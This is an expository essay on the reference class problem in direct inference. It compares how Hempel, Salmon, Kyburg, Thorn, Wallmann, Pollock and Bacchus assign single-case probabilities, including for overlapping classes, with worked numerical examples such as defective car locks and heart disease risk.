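A similar rule developed in the philosophy of explanation. In *Maximal Specificity and Lawlikeness in Probabilistic Explanation*, Hempel (1968) asked when a statistic can explain a single event. He assumed, for illustration, that 90% of people infected with the malaria parasite develop malaria, and that 95% of people with one copy of the sickle-cell gene do not. Jones has both the parasite and the gene. We could cite the 90% to explain his falling ill, or the 95% to explain his staying well. Hempel thought that an explanation should show why we had reason to expect what happened, and that we cannot have had reason to expect both outcomes.

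His requirement of maximal specificity is meant to prevent this. We may explain an event by a frequency in a class only if that frequency stays the same in every narrower class we know the case belongs to. He makes an exception for frequencies that follow from mathematics alone, such as the 100% rate of malaria among people who have malaria. If 95% of people with both the gene and the parasite stay well, the 90% frequency fails the requirement. We can then explain Jones's good health by the gene, with or without mentioning the parasite.

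Hempel's critics soon found similar troublesome classes. W. C. Humphreys pointed out that Jones will usually belong to some known group of, say, four people with the gene and the parasite. The share who stay well can be 75% or 100%, but never 95%, so no explanation would pass. Ryszard Wójcicki proposed a class like Eric's, made up of patients with a condition that prevents quick recovery, plus Jones.

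Hempel answered that explanations depend on laws, and that not every description can appear in a law. Logic alone must not limit a suitable description to a finite number of members, which rules out a list of four people. Nor must logic alone guarantee that the description applies to a named individual, which rules out "has the condition or is Jones".

These conditions are clearer than projectibility, but they are too weak. If Jones is in bed 7, we could replace "or is Jones" with "or is in bed 7". The new class meets the conditions, because it does not follow from logic alone that Jones is in bed 7, and the description does not limit the number of members. Yet the class is just as misleading. Hempel himself regarded the conditions as necessary but not sufficient.

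Another critic, Gerald Massey, complained that the requirement demanded an unreasonable number of statistics, one for every narrower class. Hempel revised it to cover only classes whose frequencies we know. This brought it closer to Reichenbach's rule, but Hempel insisted that the two serve different purposes. After the mechanic has found the lock broken, the owner's probability that it is broken is 1. That probability doesn't explain why the lock broke, so to answer that she has to go back to what she knows about the plant. Fetzer (1977), in *Reichenbach, Reference Classes, and Single Case ‘Probabilities’*, treats it as an open question whether prediction and explanation call for the same class.

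### The broadest class that nothing divides

Salmon (1971), in *Statistical Explanation*, objected that Hempel's account let in irrelevant facts. Suppose John Jones regularly takes his wife's birth control pills, and someone cites this to explain why he has not become pregnant. Every man who takes the pills avoids pregnancy, and so does every narrower group of such men, so the explanation passes Hempel's test even though the pills are irrelevant. Salmon granted that a small change to Hempel's requirement could exclude such cases, but he thought it was the wrong kind of requirement.

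He proposed using the broadest homogeneous class. A property C is statistically relevant to B within a class A if P(B | A and C) differs from P(B | A). A class is homogeneous for B if no property is statistically relevant to B within it, apart from properties that we can recognize only by already knowing which members have B. For John Jones, the class of men is homogeneous, so narrowing it to men who take the pills doesn't change the probability.

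To estimate the probability that a man will be alive in ten years, Salmon would narrow the class from humans to Americans, then to American men, to those aged 42, to steeplejacks among them, and finally to those with advanced lung cancer. He would not narrow it further to those with blue eyes or even-numbered licence plates, because he expects their survival rate to be the same.

In practice, Salmon's rule and Reichenbach's often give the same probability. If we know that a narrower class has a different frequency, the wider one is not homogeneous, so Salmon's rule also requires us to narrow it. If the frequency is the same, both classes give the same probability. Thorn's theorem gives no reason to prefer one rule over the other, since dividing a class into parts with equal frequencies does not change the accuracy.

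The rules differ when we have to estimate the frequencies. Dividing the plant's cars by day of sale would leave fewer cars in each group, and so weaker evidence about each, with no gain. This is a good reason to prefer Salmon's rule. His definition also excludes Eric's class, because we could not tell who belongs to that class without first knowing who has hepatitis. However, Thorn notes that Salmon's classes are infinite sequences of events in time, and that it is not obvious how to extend his account to an ordinary population such as dogs or cars.

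Salmon did not think his rule always gave a unique answer. He imagined an endless series of draws from an urn in which a quarter of the prime-numbered draws and three quarters of the even-numbered draws are red. Each of these classes could be homogeneous. The second draw is the only one that belongs to both, since 2 is the only even prime, and a class with one member has no long-run frequency that could decide between the two probabilities.

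True homogeneity may also be rare. In *Comments on ‘Hempel's ambiguity’ by J. Alberto Coffa*, Salmon (1974) discusses the view that a class is homogeneous only if all or none of its members have the property. In his earlier essay he had offered radioactive atoms as a counterexample. A certain share of them decay in a given time, and no known property picks out a group with a different rate. He thought that whether such a property exists was a question for physics, not logic.

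Salmon accepted weaker standards for everyday purposes. A class is epistemically homogeneous if we suspect that some factor divides it but don't know what the factor is. It is practically homogeneous if we know the factor but find it too much trouble to check, as with the exact force and angle of a coin toss. The power-lock cars from the plant are at best homogeneous in one of these weaker senses. Something caused 840 of their locks to fail but not the other 1,960. If it turns out to be a bad batch of springs, the owner can look up which batch went into her car.

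## When the narrower class has the poorer statistics

The owner may find out which batch of springs went into her car, but mechanics may have examined only ten cars from that batch. Narrow classes have fewer members than wide ones, so people usually know the frequencies within them less exactly. Reichenbach asked for the narrowest class with reliable statistics, but he didn't say how reliable they must be. Thorn's accuracy theorems don't settle this either, because they assume that we know the frequency in the narrow class or at least have sound expectations about it.

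Bacchus and colleagues give an extreme example. Suppose the share of birds that chirp lies somewhere from 70% to 80%, while all we know about magpies is that their share is no higher than 99%. If Tweety is a magpie, the narrowest-class rule tells us to use the statistics for magpies, so the probability that she chirps is between 0% and 99%. Oddly, we would get a narrower range if we knew slightly less. If the rate for magpies could be anything from 0% to 100%, we would have no statistics for them and could use the 70% to 80% for birds.

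### The strength rule

Kyburg's solution depends on whether the two ranges conflict, which they do if neither contains the other. The range for birds lies inside the range for magpies, so nothing we know suggests that magpies chirp more or less than other birds. *Evaluating Defaults* describes such cases as showing no conflict, "just less precision in one". When ranges do not conflict, Kyburg's strength rule selects the more precise one, so the probability that Tweety chirps is between 0.7 and 0.8. When they do conflict, he uses the range for the narrower class, however vague it is.

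Loui (2013), in *Computing Reference Classes*, describes a computer program that applies Kyburg's rules. His examples are about the New York Mets, a baseball team, and their chance of winning a home game when a particular pitcher and batter are playing:

| Range for the wider class | Range for the narrower class | Conflict? | Range to use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 to 0.80 (birds) | 0 to 0.99 (magpies) | No | 0.70 to 0.80 |
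| 0.30 to 0.50 (home games) | 0 to 1 (with both players) | No | 0.30 to 0.50 |
| 0.40 to 0.80 (home games) | 0.10 to 0.60 (with both players) | Yes | 0.10 to 0.60 |

A vague range for a narrower class should sometimes override a precise figure for a broader one. Suppose that a survey of Xians in one seaside town puts the rate of defective locks there between 20% and 45%. That range is much less precise than the 9% for all Xians, but it shows that 9% is too low for the town. An owner who lives there would be wrong to use 9% just because it is more precise.

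The last row of the table is less clear. The Mets' record could be 50% both with the two players and in all home games, so the two ranges may well agree. Kyburg still discards the range for the wider class altogether, whereas many people would take the overlap, from 0.40 to 0.60.

Kyburg did not intend the strength rule as a default assumption that magpies chirp at the same rate as birds in general, although it resembles one. *Semantics for Probabilistic Inference* (2013) calls it "generally unwarranted" to assume that a subset has the same frequency as the wider set. On his view, we can give Tweety a probability of chirping between 0.7 and 0.8 without believing that 70% to 80% of magpies chirp.

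### Three principles in order

Kyburg and Teng (2009), in *Evidential Probability*, start from two ideas: probabilities should reflect frequencies in the world, and the probability of a particular event should depend on everything we know about it. They apply three principles in turn:

1. Richness: if two figures conflict, and one takes account of several features together while the other covers only some of them, drop the less complete one. In Kyburg's example of the ten urns, the figure for pairs of an urn and a ball replaces the figure for balls alone.
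2. Specificity: if two of the remaining figures conflict and one class lies inside the other, drop the figure for the wider class.
3. Strength: use the sharpest range that remains. (If conflicting ranges remain because their classes merely overlap, use a range wide enough to cover them.)

The order matters. If strength came first, the 9% for all Xians would beat the survey of the seaside town.

When several classes are nested, Kyburg and Teng begin with the narrowest and remove every wider class whose range conflicts with it. They then do the same with the next narrowest class that is left, and so on. The philosopher Christian Wallmann objects that a tiny change in the figures can completely change the result. In his example, each of five classes lies inside the next:

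| Class | Original range | After one small change |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (narrowest) | 0.20 to 0.80 | 0.20 to 0.80 |
| 2 | 0.19 to 0.60 | 0.20 to 0.60 |
| 3 | 0.40 to 0.80 | 0.40 to 0.80 |
| 4 | 0.20 to 0.30 | 0.20 to 0.30 |
| 5 (widest) | 0.21 to 0.22 | 0.21 to 0.22 |
| Result | 0.40 to 0.80 | 0.21 to 0.22 |

With the original figures, class 1 rules out class 2, because class 2's lower limit of 0.19 is just outside the range for class 1. Class 3 then rules out classes 4 and 5, and the answer is the narrowest remaining range, 0.40 to 0.80. If the lower limit for class 2 rises to 0.20, class 2 remains and rules out class 3. Classes 4 and 5 then remain too, and the answer is 0.21 to 0.22.

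Real data make this worse, because the limits of a range usually depend on how sure we want to be. Suppose that three of the ten cars from the owner's batch of springs have defective locks. By a standard method, which produces an interval that contains the true rate in at least 95% of samples, the 95% confidence interval for the whole batch runs from about 7% to 65%. This interval contains 9%, so the strength rule gives the owner a probability of 0.09, and the ten cars have no effect on the answer. The 80% interval from the same data runs from about 12% to 55%. It excludes 9%, so the owner should now use 12% to 55%, and the figures for the other Xians no longer count.

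### Guessing the colour of a ball

Wallmann's second objection is that Kyburg and Teng treat every value in a range alike. If a range comes from a sample, values near the middle usually fit the sample much better than values at the ends. So if the figure for the wider class only just falls inside the range, it is a poor guess for the narrower class.

He borrows an example from the philosopher Mark Stone. Of the balls the Ace Urn Company orders, 51% are red and, we can suppose, the rest are black. Of the balls its Taiwan division orders, between 1% and 52% are red. A chef offers us an excellent meal if we correctly guess the colour of a ball from one of the Taiwan urns. Since 51% lies inside the range for Taiwan, under the strength rule the probability of red is 0.51 and we should guess red. Stone and Wallmann would guess black, because nearly all the values in the range are below one half.

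This argument is persuasive, but it depends on how we got the range, which the range alone doesn't show. If the division had ordered its balls from the same mixture as everybody else, and a clerk had only ruled out shares above 52%, red might still be the better guess.

Someone who has to act also needs to turn a range into a decision. To keep the worst possible loss small, Williamson would choose the value in the range nearest to one half. If a sample suggests a rate of 25%, with a range of 10% to 40%, he would choose 40%, which is cautious but hardly the best estimate of the rate.

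### The expected frequency

Thorn tries to remove the conflict by replacing the vague figure for the narrow class with a precise one, its expected frequency:

expected frequency = sum of (frequency × probability of that frequency)

Thorn argues that an individual's probability should equal the expected frequency in the class, because direct inference treats the individual like a random member of that class. If we know the frequency for certain, the expected frequency is the same number. Even a class with one member has an expected frequency, so Thorn can use the narrowest class without being left with the useless statement that the frequency is "either 0 or 1".

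He illustrates the method with a soldier called Bill, who belongs to Company B. The company has 100 soldiers, 25 of whom are non-commissioned officers (NCOs). Bill is in its command unit, which has ten members. Company B is either an artillery or an infantry company, but we don't know which. We do know that the share of NCOs in the command unit is 20% in one of these types and 30% in the other. What is the probability that Bill is an NCO?

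Thorn counts the possible groups of ten soldiers. A group with two NCOs contains two of the 25 NCOs and eight of the other 75 soldiers, and a group with three NCOs contains three of the 25 and seven of the 75. Writing C(n, k) for the number of ways to choose k things from n, the numbers of groups are:

two NCOs: C(25, 2) × C(75, 8)
three NCOs: C(25, 3) × C(75, 7)

The numbers are enormous, but their ratio is simply 2,550 to 2,300. Groups with two NCOs therefore make up 52.6% of the groups that fit what we know, and groups with three make up 47.4%. The expected frequency is

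0.2 × 0.526 + 0.3 × 0.474 ≈ 0.247

Thorn prints weights of 0.515 and 0.485 and a result of 0.2485, but his formula gives the figures above. The slip does not affect his argument. He also points out that the size of the company does not matter much. With the same share of NCOs, the result is 0.250 for a company of 20 and approaches 0.247 as the company grows.

If we knew nothing about the command unit, it could have anywhere from no NCOs to ten. About 4.8% of all groups of ten have none, 18.1% have one, and so on. The average share of NCOs over all these groups is exactly 25%, so Bill's probability would be the ordinary default of 0.25. Thorn uses his count for the narrowest class about which we have some real information, and the default for anything narrower, down to Bill himself.

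### Why the count is too confident

Wallmann tests the method by changing the larger of the two possible shares:

| Possible shares of NCOs in the command unit | Expected frequency |
|---|---|
| 20% or 30% | 0.247 |
| 20% or 40% | 0.267 |
| 20% or 50% | 0.246 |
| 20% or 60% | 0.216 |
| 20% or 70% | 0.203 |

As the larger share rises from 40% to 70%, the probability that Bill is an NCO falls. Wallmann finds this unreasonable. The fall need not be a mistake, since 70% would be a surprising share in a company with 25% NCOs, and we should give it less weight than 40%. But Thorn's method gives it too little weight. Groups of ten with two NCOs outnumber groups with seven by 156 to 1, so the method nearly rules out 70%.

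Those odds would be right if the army had drawn the command unit at random, but it presumably chose people to command. Thorn's story also suggests a better way to set the weights. If half of all companies are artillery, the two possible shares, 20% and 70%, should each have a weight of one half, and the probability for Bill would be 0.45 instead of 0.203.

The weights become more extreme as the classes get larger. If a company of 1,000 has a command unit of 100, about 95% of the possible groups of 100 have between 17% and 33% NCOs. If we know only that the unit's share is between 20% and 40%, Thorn's method gives 0.257. Raising the upper limit from 40% to 100% doesn't change this result, because hardly any groups have more than 40%.

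For large classes, then, Thorn's method gives nearly the same answer as the strength rule. For example, if the Ace Urn Company's Taiwan division orders 100 balls out of a much larger total, the method gives a probability of about 0.48 for red, so we should guess black. If it orders 10,000, the probability is about 0.51, so we should guess red. It is hard to see why a bigger order should change our guess when all we know about the division is the same vague range.

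The count gives a stranger result when we apply it to samples. Suppose that 1,000 cars in a fleet of 10,000 Xians have springs from the owner's batch, and that 900 cars in the whole fleet have defective locks. Mechanics examine ten cars from the batch and find three defective locks. If every selection of 1,000 cars is equally likely to be the batch, the other 990 are a random selection from the 9,990 unexamined cars, of which 897, or 8.98%, have defective locks. Finding three defective locks in ten cars should raise our estimate for the rest of the batch, but under this assumption it slightly lowers the estimate, from 9% to 8.98%.

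### Wallmann's natural distribution

Wallmann argues that the overconfidence arises because the classes people study are not typical subsets, which is the weakness in Pollock's counting argument. Smoking rates in the United States vary widely with gender, age, education and poverty. Differences this large would almost never occur among arbitrary subsets of Americans of the same size.

He proposes to use only the subclasses that people actually rely on when they infer probabilities from statistics. The natural distribution describes how the frequencies in those subclasses vary. It can still have the wide class's frequency as its average, but it is much more spread out than the distribution for arbitrary subsets. Wallmann uses it as the prior in a Bayesian analysis, and then updates it with the sample from the narrow class. For each possible frequency v,

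new probability of v ∝ natural probability of v × probability of the sample if v is true

where ∝ means "is proportional to". The probability for the individual is the average of the possible frequencies, weighted by their new probabilities.

One of his examples is Roland, a 32-year-old Austrian man. Of all Austrian men, 27.3% smoke. In another example, eight of 16 people randomly sampled from a narrow class have the property. If we apply these numbers to Austrian men of Roland's age, eight of the 16 men sampled smoke. The probability of this result is proportional to v⁸(1 − v)⁸, where v is the smoking rate among all Austrian men of his age. It is about 3,500 times as large if v is 50% as if v is 10%.

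Wallmann does not supply a natural distribution, so the one below is invented. It has three possible smoking rates and an average of about 27%:

| Smoking rate at Roland's age | Probability before the sample | Probability after the sample |
|---|---|---|
| 15% | 0.25 | 0.004 |
| 27% | 0.50 | 0.291 |
| 40% | 0.25 | 0.704 |

The new average is 36%, which lies between the 27.3% for all Austrian men and the 50% in the sample. As the sample grew, the figure for all Austrian men would gradually lose its influence. The strength rule can't adjust the weight this way, since it either uses a range or drops it.

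The weak point is the natural distribution. Wallmann suggests that we could estimate it by collecting inferences that people have really made and recording the frequencies in the subclasses they used. The estimate would depend on which inferences we collect. Smoking rates may vary a great deal between levels of education and very little between months of birth, and people have compiled statistics for both. To choose a collection for Roland's age group, we have to decide which other classes it resembles, and that decision is another choice of reference class.

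### Partial pooling

When statisticians have small samples from many groups, they use a similar method called partial pooling, which gives each group an estimate between its own rate and the rate for all the groups combined. For the owner of the car with the suspect springs, the estimate would fall between 0.30, the rate among the ten cars from her batch, and 0.09, the combined rate.

A convenient way to do this is to treat the wide class's rate as if it came from an imaginary sample. Suppose that the 9% is worth 20 cars. Those 20 cars would contain 20 × 0.09 = 1.8 defective locks, and the real sample has three in ten cars, so the estimate is

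(1.8 + 3) / (20 + 10) = 4.8/30 = 0.16

The result is a weighted average of 0.09 and 0.30, with two thirds of the weight on 0.09 because the imaginary sample is twice as large as the real one. If mechanics examined more cars and kept finding defects in 30% of them, the estimate would be 0.265 after 100 cars and 0.296 after 1,000.

Why 20 cars? The number should depend on how much the defect rate really varies from batch to batch. If every batch had nearly the same rate, the 9% would be an excellent guide to any of them, and we should put three defects in ten down to bad luck. If batches differed widely, the 9% would be a poor guide. The usual model describes the variation between batches with a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves for quantities between 0 and 1. In this model, an average rate r that is worth m cars corresponds to a standard deviation between batches of

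√(r(1 − r)/(m + 1))

With r = 0.09 and m = 20, this is about 6 percentage points. Other amounts of variation give different estimates from the same ten cars:

| Standard deviation between batches | Cars that the 9% is worth | Estimate for the owner's batch |
|---|---|---|
| 2 points | 204 | 0.10 |
| 6 points | 20 | 0.16 |
| 15 points | 2.6 | 0.26 |

Statisticians can estimate this variation from other batches, but small samples make it difficult. If every batch had a true rate of 9%, the rates observed in samples of ten cars would still have a standard deviation of 9 points by chance. If the true rates themselves had a standard deviation of 6 points, the observed rates would have one of about 11. Anyone with samples from only a few batches would struggle to tell these two cases apart, yet the owner's estimate depends heavily on which is true.

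Even the right average and the right amount of variation may not be enough to give the right probability. Suppose 28% of Xians have springs from bad batches, in which 30% of locks are defective, and the other 72% have springs from good batches, in which 1% are. The overall rate is still about 9%. Three defects in ten cars are over 900 times as likely to have come from a bad batch as from a good one, even allowing for the greater number of cars with good springs, so the owner's probability should be 0.30. A beta distribution with the same average and standard deviation would give only about 0.24, because it allows for many batches with rates in between.

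Pooling also makes some estimates worse. If the owner's batch has a defect rate of 30%, the unpooled estimate of 0.30 was right and the pooled estimate of 0.16 is much too low. Statisticians accept such errors because most extreme results in small samples are partly luck, so pulling them towards the average reduces the total error across all the batches. But if the owner has independent reasons to suspect her batch, such as a recall notice, she should include them in the prior or compare her batch with other recalled batches. The calculation also assumes that the ten cars are a fair sample. If they were in the garage because their locks had jammed, the unpooled 30% would be too high.

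Finally, we have to choose which wide class to pool with. If all the cars with these springs came from the plant with the bad record, the plant's 26% would be a better starting point than the 9% for all Xians. With the same weight of 20 cars, the estimate would be 8.2/30, or about 0.27. Loui raised this problem for Bayesians who want to learn from the Mets' past results. They could use all home games, home games with a certain pitcher, or games with a certain batter, and these samples differ in size as well as in results. He wrote that there may be Bayesian ways to choose, but that they are still answers to the question of which reference class to use.

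## When two classes overlap and neither contains the other

Suppose that 90% of Quakers are pacifists but only 20% of Republicans are. What is the probability that a Quaker Republican is a pacifist? Kyburg takes the puzzle from logicians, who call it the Nixon Diamond after Richard Nixon, who was both. Under the rule of the narrowest class, we would use the rate among Quaker Republicans, but nobody has measured it. Neither group contains the other, so the rule gives no reason to prefer one rate over the other.

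Bacchus and colleagues describe a similar problem in medicine. In their example, Fred has high cholesterol and smokes heavily. Heart disease develops in 15% of people with high cholesterol and 9% of heavy smokers, but there are no figures for people with both traits.

If we know only the rate in each class, the probability axioms allow any rate from 0 to 1 among people who belong to both. Suppose 150 of 1,000 people with high cholesterol develop heart disease, as do 90 of 1,000 heavy smokers. If 50 people belong to both groups, anywhere from none to all 50 of them could develop it. Knowing the size of the overlap can narrow the range. If 500 people belonged to both groups, at most 90 of them (18%) could develop heart disease, because only 90 of the smokers do.

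### Letting the two figures cancel

Williamson quotes Reichenbach's advice for overlapping classes: "we shall choose their common class". Fred's physician should therefore collect statistics on heavy smokers with high cholesterol, and until she has them she has no number for Fred. Pollock's early work also leaves her without a number, because the inferences to 0.15 and 0.09 contradict each other and neither takes priority, so both fail. Kyburg calls this mutual interference, and according to Bacchus and colleagues, his system gives Fred a probability somewhere between 0 and 1.

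This caution has some merit, because two medicines that rarely harm anyone separately can be dangerous together, and nobody could infer this from their separate rates of harm.

But the physician had a usable figure of 0.15 before she learned that Fred smokes, and it seems odd that learning more should leave her without one. Bacchus and colleagues object that such probabilities are meant to guide action when deduction doesn't settle the matter, and the physician still has to decide how to treat Fred.

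The cautious rule also goes wrong when the two figures agree. Pollock imagines that Bernard tests positive on two unrelated tests for a rare disease. Suppose that for each test, 40% of the people who test positive have the disease. The two inferences don't conflict, so neither cancels the other, and the rule gives Bernard a probability of 0.4. Surely two positive results should count for more than one. Kyburg and Teng's later system uses the smallest range that covers both figures. It gives Fred a range from 0.09 to 0.15, but it also gives Bernard exactly 0.4.

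A more permissive answer is to accept either figure. Thorn (2019), in *A Formal Solution to Reichenbach’s Reference Class Problem*, describes Bacchus's 1990 account as "credulous", the logicians' term for a reasoner who may adopt any one of several conflicting conclusions. Fred's physician could then use 0.15 and a colleague with the same records could use 0.09. Each would have a number to act on but would be ignoring a relevant fact about Fred for no reason. Neither could arrive at a risk above 15%, though many people would expect one for someone with both traits. By 1996 Bacchus and his colleagues were arguing that the two figures should be combined.

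### When we know how the case was chosen

Kyburg doubted that any fully general method could settle these conflicts, but he thought we could settle some of them. One involves a room with 100 balls in ten urns. Picking an urn at random and then a ball from it gives a 0.745 probability of black, even though only half the balls in the room are black.

Neither class contains the other, since one consists of balls and the other of draws. Kyburg's Bayesian principle makes them comparable by turning the balls into pairs. If we pair each of the ten urns with each of the 100 balls, whether or not the ball is in that urn, half of the 1,000 pairs include a black ball, just as half of the balls in the room are black. A draw is also a pair of an urn and a ball, but a more specific one, because the ball has to come out of that urn. The figure for draws therefore overrides the figure for the room. (Kyburg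 adds that no set of balls in the room could have a frequency of 0.745. In fact 41 black balls and 14 others would, but nobody would have a reason to pick out that set.)

The principle depends on knowing the procedure. If someone had tipped all the urns onto the floor before picking a ball, 0.5 would be right. Fred's physician knows of no two-stage procedure that produced Fred, so she needs another way to combine her figures.

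### Pollock's combination rule

Pollock, in *Joint Probabilities*, adds a third figure, the rate in the whole population from which both groups come. If r and s are the rates in the two groups and a is the rate in the population, his estimate for people in both groups is

rs(1 − a) / (rs + a(1 − r − s))

This follows exactly from two assumptions of independence, which Pollock calls Y-independence. In Fred's case, they are:

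1. Among people who develop heart disease, heavy smoking is as common in those with high cholesterol as it is overall.
2. The same is true among people who do not develop heart disease.

Suppose that 5% of a population of 100,000 develop heart disease, that 20,000 people have high cholesterol and that 10,000 smoke heavily. (These three figures are invented, and the sizes of the two groups make no difference to the answer.)

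| Group | Develop heart disease | Do not |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 5,000 | 95,000 |
| High cholesterol | 3,000 | 17,000 |
| Heavy smokers | 900 | 9,100 |
| Both, by the two assumptions | 540 | 1,628 |

Of the 5,000 people who develop heart disease, 900 (18%) smoke heavily. By assumption 1, 18% of the 3,000 of them with high cholesterol also smoke heavily, which is 540 people. The same step in the other column gives 1,628. The two groups total 2,168, so Fred's probability is 540 out of 2,168, or about 0.25.

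The rule is easier to understand in terms of odds, which are the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it doesn't:

combined odds = (odds from r × odds from s) / odds from a

Both the 15% and the 9% already reflect how common heart disease is in general. Multiplying their odds would count that general rate twice, so we divide once by its odds.

Fred's result depends heavily on a, the general rate of heart disease. It is 0.25 if a is 5%, 0.14 if a is 10%, and 0.11 if a is 12%. In the last two cases, heavy smokers have a lower rate of heart disease than the general population, so learning that Fred smokes heavily lowers the estimate for him from 0.15. For Bernard, if 10% of people with his symptoms have the disease, two positive tests raise the probability that he has it to 0.8.

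Pollock uses the same kind of counting argument he used for a single class to justify making the two assumptions when we have no data on them. Nearly all ways of choosing three sets with the given rates come very close to satisfying both assumptions. But here too, the groups that people study may not be typical.

Pollock also tested the rule in an experiment. Thirteen people each scanned 100 paragraphs for the words "box" and "cat", with five seconds per paragraph. For every pair of participants, he used the rule to predict how often a word was really missing when neither had seen it, and compared that with the observed frequency. Over the 78 pairs, the observed frequency averaged 0.995 times the predicted one, with a mean deviation of 0.013.

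The fit is close, but this was not a hard test. "Cat" was missing from 65% of the paragraphs. If each participant spotted it in 80% of the paragraphs that contained it, the rule predicts that the word is missing from 97.9% of the paragraphs where neither participant sees it. With an incorrect general rate of 50%, it would predict 98.9%. The two predictions differ by less than the experiment's mean deviation.

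To combine more than two sources, one can apply the rule repeatedly, in any order. In Pollock's example, ten sensors watch for an event with a general rate of 15%. Six report the event, and each of those reports alone gives it a probability between 0.68 and 0.90. The other four report nothing, and each of those results alone gives a probability between 0.03 and 0.12. With a general rate of 15%, the rule gives a combined probability of more than 0.999999. Pollock gives 0.25, which is the result for a general rate of 50%. The higher figure is reliable only if the sensors never go wrong for a shared reason.

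### Two causes of one disease

Pollock says not to use the rule when both traits are causes, as they are for Fred. His example is a man who may have been poisoned, shot or both. Learning that the man died makes poisoning more likely. But if we also know that someone shot him, the bullet may explain the death, so his death is weaker evidence of poisoning. Among people who died, then, poisoning is less common in those who were shot than it is overall, and the first assumption fails.

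Pollock also calculates how far off the rule is when an assumption fails. Among people who develop heart disease, let α be the share of heavy smokers among those with high cholesterol, divided by the share of heavy smokers in the whole group. Let β be the same ratio among people who stay healthy. The true odds are the rule's odds multiplied by α/β. When both factors are causes, Pollock expects α to be below 1 and β to equal 1, so the rule gives only an upper limit on the true odds.

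This is right if the causes act separately. Suppose that smoking and high cholesterol are unrelated in the population, and that each adds its own independent chance of heart disease. With a general rate of 5%, Fred's chance of staying healthy is then 0.85 × 0.91 / 0.95, or about 0.81, and his risk is 0.19. But causes can strengthen each other. If smoking multiplies everyone's risk by the same factor, whatever their cholesterol, Fred's risk is 0.15 × 0.09 / 0.05 = 0.27, which is above Pollock's limit of 0.25. The physician can't tell from her three figures which assumption is closer to the truth.

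The owner of the red Xian faces the same kind of uncertainty about her two figures, 30% for power-lock cars from the bad plant and 2% for red cars. With the general rate of 9%, Pollock's rule gives her 0.08. But red cars may have few bad locks only because the bad plant rarely paints cars red. The plant's paint orders would show whether this is true, so they would help her more than any formula. If colour makes no difference among cars of the same type, the 2% means that only about 3% of red Xians are power-lock cars from that plant, compared with 28% of all Xians. Her car would be one of those few, and her probability should be 0.30.

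### The random-worlds rule

Bacchus and colleagues reach a different formula by averaging over every possible state of the world that fits the known figures:

rs / (rs + (1 − r)(1 − s))

This is the same as Dempster's rule of combination, a method for combining independent pieces of evidence. It gives the Quaker Republican a 0.69 probability of being a pacifist. If half of Republicans were pacifists, the probability would be 0.90, the same as the rate for Quakers. If 80% of each group were pacifists, it would be 0.94.

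For Fred the formula gives a risk of about 0.017, well below the 15% and 9% rates of the two groups, because it is Pollock's rule with a general rate of one half. If half of all people developed heart disease, a rate of 15% would be strong evidence that high cholesterol protects against it, and a rate of 9% would be even stronger evidence that smoking does. The averaging has this effect because it treats people in neither group, for whom there are no figures, as equally likely to develop heart disease or not.

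The theorem behind the formula assumes that each pair of groups has exactly one member in common, so that Nixon, for example, is the only Quaker Republican. Bacchus and colleagues say it is enough for the overlap to be a very small part of both groups. But many heavy smokers have high cholesterol, and nothing in Fred's example suggests otherwise, so the theorem does not support the figure of 0.017 for him.

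Without that condition, averaging over the worlds that fit the 15% and the 9% gives about 0.048. This is still below both rates, because the averaging implies that about 26% of all people develop heart disease. Pollock's version of his rule for an unknown general rate gives the same result. If we add that the general rate is 5%, the averaging gives 0.25, which agrees with Pollock. The two approaches therefore differ over Fred mainly in whether they include the general rate, which any physician would know.

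Whether evidence counts for or against a conclusion can depend on the general rate. Bacchus and colleagues describe Morgan, a Republican banker, and suppose that 20% of Republicans and 20% of bankers are pacifists. Kyburg's strength rule gives a probability of 0.2 that Morgan is a pacifist. Bacchus and colleagues think it should be lower, because they see two pieces of evidence against his being one. But if only 5% of people are pacifists, both groups are unusually pacifist, and Pollock's rule raises the probability to 0.54.

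When we have rules instead of measured rates, the random-worlds formula may give no answer. If Quakers are almost always pacifists and Republicans almost never are, r approaches 1, s approaches 0, and the formula approaches 0/0. The result then depends on which rule is closer to having no exceptions. Bacchus and colleagues compare this with Reiter's default logic, which also leaves two possible sets of conclusions about Nixon. If we assume the two rules are equally strong, the probability that he is a pacifist is one half.

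### Thorn's pairs

Thorn arrives at the same formula without averaging over worlds and without assuming anything about the size of the overlap. He wants to show that even someone who accepts the rule of the narrowest class can get a number from two overlapping classes. In his example, Robert lives in a south-facing apartment on the third floor. Of the residents of south-facing apartments, 60% own a car, and of third-floor residents, 40% do. With ten people in each group, the method works as follows:

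1. Pair each south-facing resident with each third-floor resident, which makes 100 pairs.
2. Keep only the pairs in which both own a car or neither does. There are 6 × 4 = 24 pairs of owners and 4 × 6 = 24 pairs of non-owners.
3. Notice that Robert paired with himself is among the pairs we keep, since he belongs to both groups and cannot differ from himself.
4. Half of the remaining pairs are car owners, so the probability that Robert owns a car is 0.5.

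Thorn counts the class of matching pairs as narrower than either group, because every pair in it contains a south-facing resident and a third-floor resident and meets a further condition. The class therefore takes precedence under the rule of the narrowest class. Thorn can calculate the frequency among the pairs, so he doesn't have to guess how many third-floor, south-facing residents own cars. He considers this an advantage over Pollock, whose counting argument makes us almost certain of the actual rate in the overlap.

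A referee pointed out that still narrower classes give different answers. Suppose the rates are 75% and 25%, so that the pairs give 0.5. If we form triples, with one person from the first group and two from the second, and keep those in which all three are alike, we get 0.25. Thorn replies that we can narrow the triples further by requiring the last two people to be the same person, which brings back 0.5. One can then respond with sets of four, and so on without end, unless the size of the sets is limited.

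Thorn admits that he has no direct argument for such a limit, but he argues indirectly that without one, the same trick would defeat every direct inference. For example, if we pair the south-facing residents with each other and keep only the pairs in which both or neither own a car, both own one in 69% of the remaining pairs, although only 60% of the residents own cars.

This result is a better reason to distrust the pairs than to limit their size, because the trick uses the same 60% twice. Most of the other matching pairs are two people who happen to be alike, but Robert matches himself whatever he owns.

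Even with a limit on size, the method would still ignore the general rate, which is its most serious problem. Under Thorn's conditions, we can know that 5% of all people develop heart disease, but we must disregard this because the population is wider than either of Fred's groups. With 100 people in each group, there are 15 × 9 = 135 pairs in which both people develop heart disease and 85 × 91 = 7,735 in which neither does, so Fred's probability is 0.017. Each of his groups has a higher rate of heart disease than average, yet the method gives him about a third of the average risk. In the population of 100,000 above, it would predict 37 cases among the 2,168 people with both traits, while Pollock's assumptions give 540.

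| Case | Rates in the two groups | General rate | Pollock's rule | Thorn's pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bernard, two positive tests | 40% and 40% | 10% | 0.80 | 0.31 |
| Fred | 15% and 9% | 5% | 0.25 | 0.017 |
| Red Xian with power locks from the plant | 30% and 2% | 9% | 0.08 | 0.009 |
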